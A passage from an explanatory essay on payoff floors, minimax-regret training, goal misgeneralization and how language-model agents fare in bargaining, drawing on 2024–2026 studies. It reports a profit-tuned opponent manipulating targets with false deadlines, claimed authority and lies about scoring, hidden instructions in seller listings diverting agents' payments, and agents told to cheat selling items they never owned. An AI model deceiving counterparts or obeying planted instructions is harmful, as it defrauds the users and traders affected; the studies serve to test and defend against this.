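| 1% | Robust Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull yields 9.6 less on average than the other arm, so the robust agent pulled it once in the typical risky run. The misinformed Bayesian kept pulling it, usually until the first disaster revealed the trap. In safe worlds, the worse arm yields 0.4 less per pull, so the robust agent's median regret of 39.6 means it chose that arm 99 times out of 100.

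The agent could not easily have learned that the world was safe. Even after 100 pulls of the better-paying arm without a disaster, there would still be a real chance that the arm was trapped, because a trapped arm goes 100 pulls without a disaster more than a third of the time.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely traps are. An agent that knows which arm has the higher payoff gains 0.4 from pulling it in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so it should avoid that arm when the chance of a risky world exceeds 4 percent. A Bayesian chooses correctly as long as its estimate of that chance is on the same side of 4 percent as the true figure. One who expected 10 percent of worlds to be risky would also have avoided the trap when the true figure was 99 percent. A robust Bayesian whose credal set included no probability above 3 percent would have taken the better arm,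 as the well-informed Bayesian did. The agent in the experiment was so cautious because its credal set included the possibility that the world was certain to be risky.

The median also leaves out the Bayesian agent's rare disasters when most worlds are safe. Including them doesn't change the ranking in that setting, because they add at most 9.6 to the average regret: one run in 100 takes place in a risky world, and its regret is at most 960.

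### Choosing training environments

In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm called the adversary chooses the tasks, or levels, on which an agent trains, for example by placing the walls of a maze. The simplest version, which *COvolve* (2026) calls a minimax adversary, picks the level where the agent's payoff is lowest.

That adversary soon finds mazes with no path to the goal, where every agent earns 0 and so learns nothing. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often this happens in a game where a mouse looks for cheese. About 18 percent of ordinary random levels were unsolvable, but in most runs, so were about 80 percent of the levels that payoff-minimizing adversaries stored for training. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. They may still have satisfied the maxmin criterion,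 because every strategy has the same worst payoff when the worst level gives every agent 0.

A regret-maximizing adversary avoids impossible levels, because every agent's regret is 0 when even the best agent earns 0. It also avoids levels that the agent has already mastered, so it concentrates on those where the agent could do better. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), if the rewards meet certain conditions and neither side can improve its strategy, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level.

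The method fails when some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze where the agent must turn left or right without knowing which side holds the goal. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns -1. Guessing averages 0, so the best strategy has a regret of 1. If ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, their regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes.

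Another of their games has 64 levers, one of which is correct. Sometimes the agent can see the answer, and sometimes it has to guess for ten times the stakes. Guessing has an unavoidable regret of about 19.7, while the largest possible regret when the answer is visible is 2. Agents trained on regret hardly ever saw the answer in training and later failed to use it when they did, although their largest regret was still as low as possible. The maxmin agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma had a similar gap, because its training concentrated on the worst case and left its behaviour elsewhere to chance.

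Beukman and colleagues address this by training in stages. After the first stage, the algorithm fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that the highest-regret levels can produce. It then minimizes the largest regret over the remaining levels, and repeats. In the lever game, the new agent guessed as well as the old one and was always right when it could see the answer. The researchers designed their games to produce stagnation and note that it had rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that those studies measured regret imprecisely, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

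### Learning the wrong goal

Regret-based training may also help with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.001 of the average payoff, so training may stop before correcting this behaviour. If the cheese is usually somewhere else after deployment, the mouse will still run skilfully to the top-left corner.

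Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of revealing levels in training is no larger than the error allowed in training. They also prove that an agent within ε of the minimax regret solution comes within ε of the best possible payoff under any new mix of the same levels. This second proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, which rules out the kind of unavoidable regret seen in the T-maze. An adversary facing the corner-seeking mouse would choose levels with the cheese elsewhere.

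In the experiments, ordinary training on random levels taught the right goal only when about 10 percent of the levels were revealing in two of the three games, and about 1 percent in the third. The best regret-based method succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. It used the exact best payoff for each level, which a program had computed in advance, and could make many variants of a revealing level once it had found one. When training contained no revealing levels, the method succeeded only if the adversary could create them by moving the cheese.

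The results were less consistent when regret was estimated. In one of the two games that needed about 10 percent, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so the mouse learns to value keys too much. The regret estimate used the highest payoff the agent had achieved in a level. In the revealing levels, chests were scarce and the agent seldom did well, so the estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked those levels. The more flexible regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training. This supports Villin and colleagues' suspicion about the cooking game, where regret also depended on estimates of the best possible payoff.

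Researchers have responded by changing what the adversary looks for. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments, and instead uses a "learnability" score that favours levels the agent solves only some of the time. This score is easier to compute, but the proofs about minimax regret don't apply to it. An agent that always runs to the corner never solves some of the revealing levels, so the score could ignore the levels that would correct the agent.

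A designer who knows an agent's exact regret still can't tell whether the agent does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a result below the best possible one may still be an improvement. Suppose the best possible payoff is 100 and the agent achieves 90, for a regret of 10. The agent has helped people if they would have had 50 without it, but has made things worse if they would have had 95.

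They propose comparing the agent's performance first with this baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Falling below the baseline isn't necessarily a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. The second comparison is with the value of a world that develops independently of human preferences, which is usually far worse. The closer an agent brings the outcome to that second value, the more catastrophic its performance. A designer who adopted this standard would set the agent's payoff floor at or near the baseline. The security value may be much lower, because it is the most the agent can guarantee once it is already in the game.

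## Language-model agents in bargaining with self-interested counterparts

When a language model bargains for a user, its security value, the highest payoff it can guarantee, is usually the payoff from no deal, because either side can refuse. The agent guarantees this payoff by never accepting a worse deal. Many of the models that researchers tested in 2026 accepted worse deals at least some of the time.

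### An opponent tuned for profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) matched six models against an opponent that an automatic search had tuned to make money from them. The opponent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The search changed only the opponent's prompt and used only the opponent's profit as feedback. In each of five rounds, it generated three variants of every prompt it had kept, tested them against the target model, and kept the four that earned the most.

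They used four games of at most ten turns:

- In ultimatum bargaining, the players divide 100 points, and each must cover a cost of 30 from its share.
- In bilateral trade, a buyer values a good at 80 and it costs the seller 40.
- In the public project game, two players each value a project at 70. It costs 100, and they get their money back if they contribute too little.
- In the first-price auction, two bidders each value an item at 30, and the higher bidder pays its own bid.

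In the first three games, failing to reach a deal gives each player 0, and the players can gain at most 40 between them. If the opponent averages more than 40, the target must average less than 0. The table gives the target's measured average in ultimatum bargaining. For trade and the project, it gives the highest average the target could have had, given what the opponent earned.

| Target | Ultimatum | Trade, at most | Project, at most | Opponent's profit in the auction |
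|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | −20.26 | −30.00 | 29.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | −8.75 | −5.50 | 20.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | −8.50 | 1.00 | 24.05 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | −5.25 | 2.25 | 27.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | −0.50 | 10.00 | 27.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 3.25 | 8.70 | 16.80 |

All six models lost points in ultimatum bargaining, although they could have earned 0 by refusing every offer. Before the search, the same opponent had taken only 20 to 22 of the 40 available points from them.

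The opponent's profit alone can hide the target's loss. In 20 games of ultimatum bargaining, the opponent averaged a profit of 39.1 points and GPT-5.2 averaged a loss of 13.1. If every game had ended in a deal, the two averages would add up to 40, and GPT-5.2 would have gained 0.9. They add up to 26, which suggests that only 13 games ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 refused some bad offers and lost about 20 points on average when it accepted one.

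The auction is different because a losing bidder pays nothing. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent paid less than 1 point on average for an item that both sides valued at 30. GPT-OSS-120B's payoff did not fall below its floor of 0, but the model was clearly exploitable.

The opponent relied more on negotiating pressure and lies about the game than on the usual jailbreaks. It made extreme opening demands, created false deadlines, claimed authority it didn't have, and misrepresented how the game would record or score an offer. Some successful prompts used only hard bargaining.

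As a defence, Wang, Politi and colleagues had each target model turn its worst games into a short list of rules, which they added to its prompt. The targets' averages in ultimatum bargaining against the same opponent then rose to between 1.55 and 9.30. This restored the floor on average, though the targets still got much less than half of the gains. When the researchers ran the search again against the defended models, the defence held in most settings but not all, though these results are preliminary.

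### Contracts worse than no deal

Some models accept losses even when no one is trying to trick them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts. A seller with a cost of 30 per unit and a buyer who resold at 60 had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. Both sides had instructions in their prompts to reject any contract with a negative expected profit.

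In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the three companies' flagship models never accepted such a contract. Their mid-tier models did so in 0.6 percent of cases, and the weakest tier did so in 19.2 percent. Most of the weakest tier's failures came from GPT-4o-mini, which failed in 36.2 percent of its cases, and Qwen2.5-14B, which failed in 20 percent. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only model in that tier that reasons before answering, failed in 2.9 percent.

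In most of the mistakes, buyers overestimated their revenue. Suppose average demand is 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and the contract is for 80 units at a total price of 4,700. A buyer that multiplies 80 by 60 expects revenue of 4,800 and a profit of 100. But it can't sell more than it bought, and half the time it will sell less. Its expected sales are about 76 units, so its expected revenue is about 4,561 and its expected loss is about 139. Sellers have an easier check, multiplying the quantity by 30, and they accepted losses less often (1.4 percent of cases, against 5.1 percent for buyers).

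The flagship models could avoid losses and still get a poor share of the gains. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the seller kept less than 9 percent.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that even frontier models accept losing deals. The models also fail to walk away when the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum and no price could suit both. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

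Training a model to bargain can make the problem worse. After training on sample negotiations, two small Qwen3 models roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate again but reduced their share. The reward was the same for sensibly refusing a deal as for accepting a losing one, so the models learned to close deals. Bargaining more firmly doesn't have to mean fewer deals, though. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, the one that opened with very aggressive offers and then made measured concessions had both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate.

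### Knowing what the counterpart wants

In poker, a good model of the opponent let an agent earn more than its security value, but language-model agents can model their counterpart accurately and still gain nothing from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. Each condition had 100 trials, and payoffs ranged from 0, the walk-away point, to 1, the agent's ideal contract.

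| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

There is no sign that sellers gained from knowing the buyer's priorities, although a seller that knows how much the buyer wants a particular warranty should be able to charge more for it. The informed seller's payoff fell by 0.044, a loss small enough that it could be chance, while the buyer's rose by 0.069. The agents' written reasoning shows that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but they then conceded on those priorities without getting much in return. The final price depended more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

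Requiring the agents to name a demand in return for each concession didn't make the contracts more efficient. When both sides were informed, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent.

A payoff floor would have done little to help these sellers. Cosentino and colleagues set each side's walk-away point at its worst feasible contract, so almost any contract was better than no deal.

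### Auctions that reward honest bids

A designer can also try to protect agents through the rules of the interaction. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding your true value does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the others do. A truthful bidder is also guaranteed a payoff of at least 0, because it never pays more than it bid.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran this auction 30 times with each of two small Llama models. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest valuation won every time with both models. The winning bid was always 90 with Llama 4 Scout, but with Llama 3.1 8B it was 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100.

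These errors cost nothing because the rivals bid too low for them to change the outcome. The item was worth 90, so an agent that bid 100 would have overpaid by 5 against a rival bid of 95, and an agent that bid 75 would have missed a profit of 10 against a rival bid of 80. The auction's guarantee covers only agents that bid truthfully. An auditor who looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the two models.

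Albayaydh and Zhao also placed a program between the agents to check every message against the auction's rules. It could stop late or badly formed bids but not untruthful ones, because those didn't break any rule.

### Markets run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market whose trades the employees carried out. In parallel test markets, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and others by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. The market wasn't adversarial, and the figures don't show whether anyone did worse than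 they would have without a deal. But the results suggest that users may not notice when a weak agent costs them money.

Agents do worse when sellers try to manipulate them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated customers' agents buying from restaurants and contractors. Instructions hidden in a seller's description often diverted all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, so a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal.

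A buyer's agent can also agree to a good price and still lose, because the seller may not deliver. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each, with the model under test controlling 20 of the agents. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 percent of the tested sellers' agreed sales went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the prompt told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4 percent across five models and 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4. The tested agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling items they had never owned.

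Wang, Shi and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that an inspection always reveals a problem and that the buyer refuses the item. Average earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the instructions to cheat. The extra profit from cheating therefore came almost entirely from buyers who had inspected an item and still paid for it. Inspections could miss the problem because, in the simulation, they returned only the quality value stored with the listing.

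### A rule for walking away

The simplest way to give an agent a floor is a reservation price, the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. Suppose an agent is selling a laptop that is worth 40 to its user if it goes unsold. If the agent refuses every price below r, its guaranteed gain compared with no deal is

$$\min(0,\; r - 40)$$

If the agent's minimum price r is 25, a persuasive buyer could get the laptop for 25, so the user could lose 15. Setting r at 40, the laptop's value to the user, rules out a loss. Raising r further doesn't improve the guarantee, because a buyer can always leave without a deal, but it can make the agent lose sales.

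Suppose five equally likely buyers have different maximum prices, and each normally settles halfway between 40 and that maximum. The table shows the user's gain when r is 40 and when it is 58. When r is 58, a buyer that would normally settle below 58 may either leave or, if its maximum allows, raise its offer to 58.

| Buyer's maximum | Usual price | Gain, r = 40 | Gain, r = 58, buyer leaves | Gain, r = 58, buyer raises offer |
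|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| 70 | 55 | 15 | 0 | 18 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 65 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average | | 15 | 9 | 16.2 |

If r is too high and the buyers leave, the agent loses three sales out of five and its average gain falls from 15 to 9. If they raise their offers instead, it loses only one sale and its average gain rises slightly. A high reservation price can therefore be a useful bargaining tactic, but it does not make the agent safer.

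Every r of 40 or more is a maxmin strategy, including one so high that the agent never sells, so the designer can pick the one with the highest expected gain without weakening the guarantee. With r at exactly 40, the floor prevents no worthwhile cooperation in a single sale, because the agent refuses only deals that would leave its user worse off. A strict floor made cooperation much harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some of that difficulty returns when the agent deals with the same buyer repeatedly, since a small loss now might win a valuable customer. A designer could then apply the floor to the total across all deals, with a safety margin.

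The rule works best when it is enforced outside the model. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, tells a buyer never to accept a price above its reservation price, but a model can miscalculate or let a counterpart talk it out of the rule. Liang and Xu's weaker models often failed to follow a similar instruction. A separate program can instead read the binding terms of each deal and block any deal that breaks the rule. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) goes further by having ordinary code choose every price, within a range that a separate pricing model sets and can update during the negotiation. The language model only turns these decisions into messages.

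Such a program would have prevented every loss in ultimatum bargaining by rejecting shares below 30. In the project game, it would have had to cap contributions at 70. It wouldn't have stopped the opponent from taking nearly all the gains, and it works only if the designer has the right figure for the no-deal payoff. Where the goods might be missing or faulty, the agent must also withhold payment until someone has checked them.

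### Measured losses and proved floors

A test against a strong opponent can show that an agent has no floor at a given level, but it can't show that the agent has one. If x is the agent's strategy and y′ is the most damaging opponent found so far, then

$$\min_y u(x, y) \le u(x, y')$$

The true worst case may be much lower than the measured result. In ultimatum bargaining, the rules limit the target's loss to 30, because its share can't be negative. Kimi-K2 averaged −2.40, so its true worst-case average is between −30 and about −2.40. GPT-OSS-120B averaged −25, which leaves a range of −30 to −25. Kimi-K2 may be safer, or the search may have missed its weaknesses. The search tried at most 60 prompts against each target, all with the same model as the opponent.

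The number of trials also matters, because a mistake that happens in one game in 20 has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 games. The flagship models Liang and Xu tested accepted no losing contracts in 720 negotiations with copies of themselves, which is good evidence that such mistakes are rare with that counterpart. When they paired flagship models from different companies, there were three losing contracts in 1,440 negotiations.

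A program can calculate an agent's exact worst case in a small poker game, but nobody can do this for a language model by checking every message a counterpart might send. With a working filter in ultimatum bargaining, however, it is easy to prove that the agent's payoff is never below 0, because every game ends either with a share of at least 30 or with no deal. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it still holds if the designer replaces the model.
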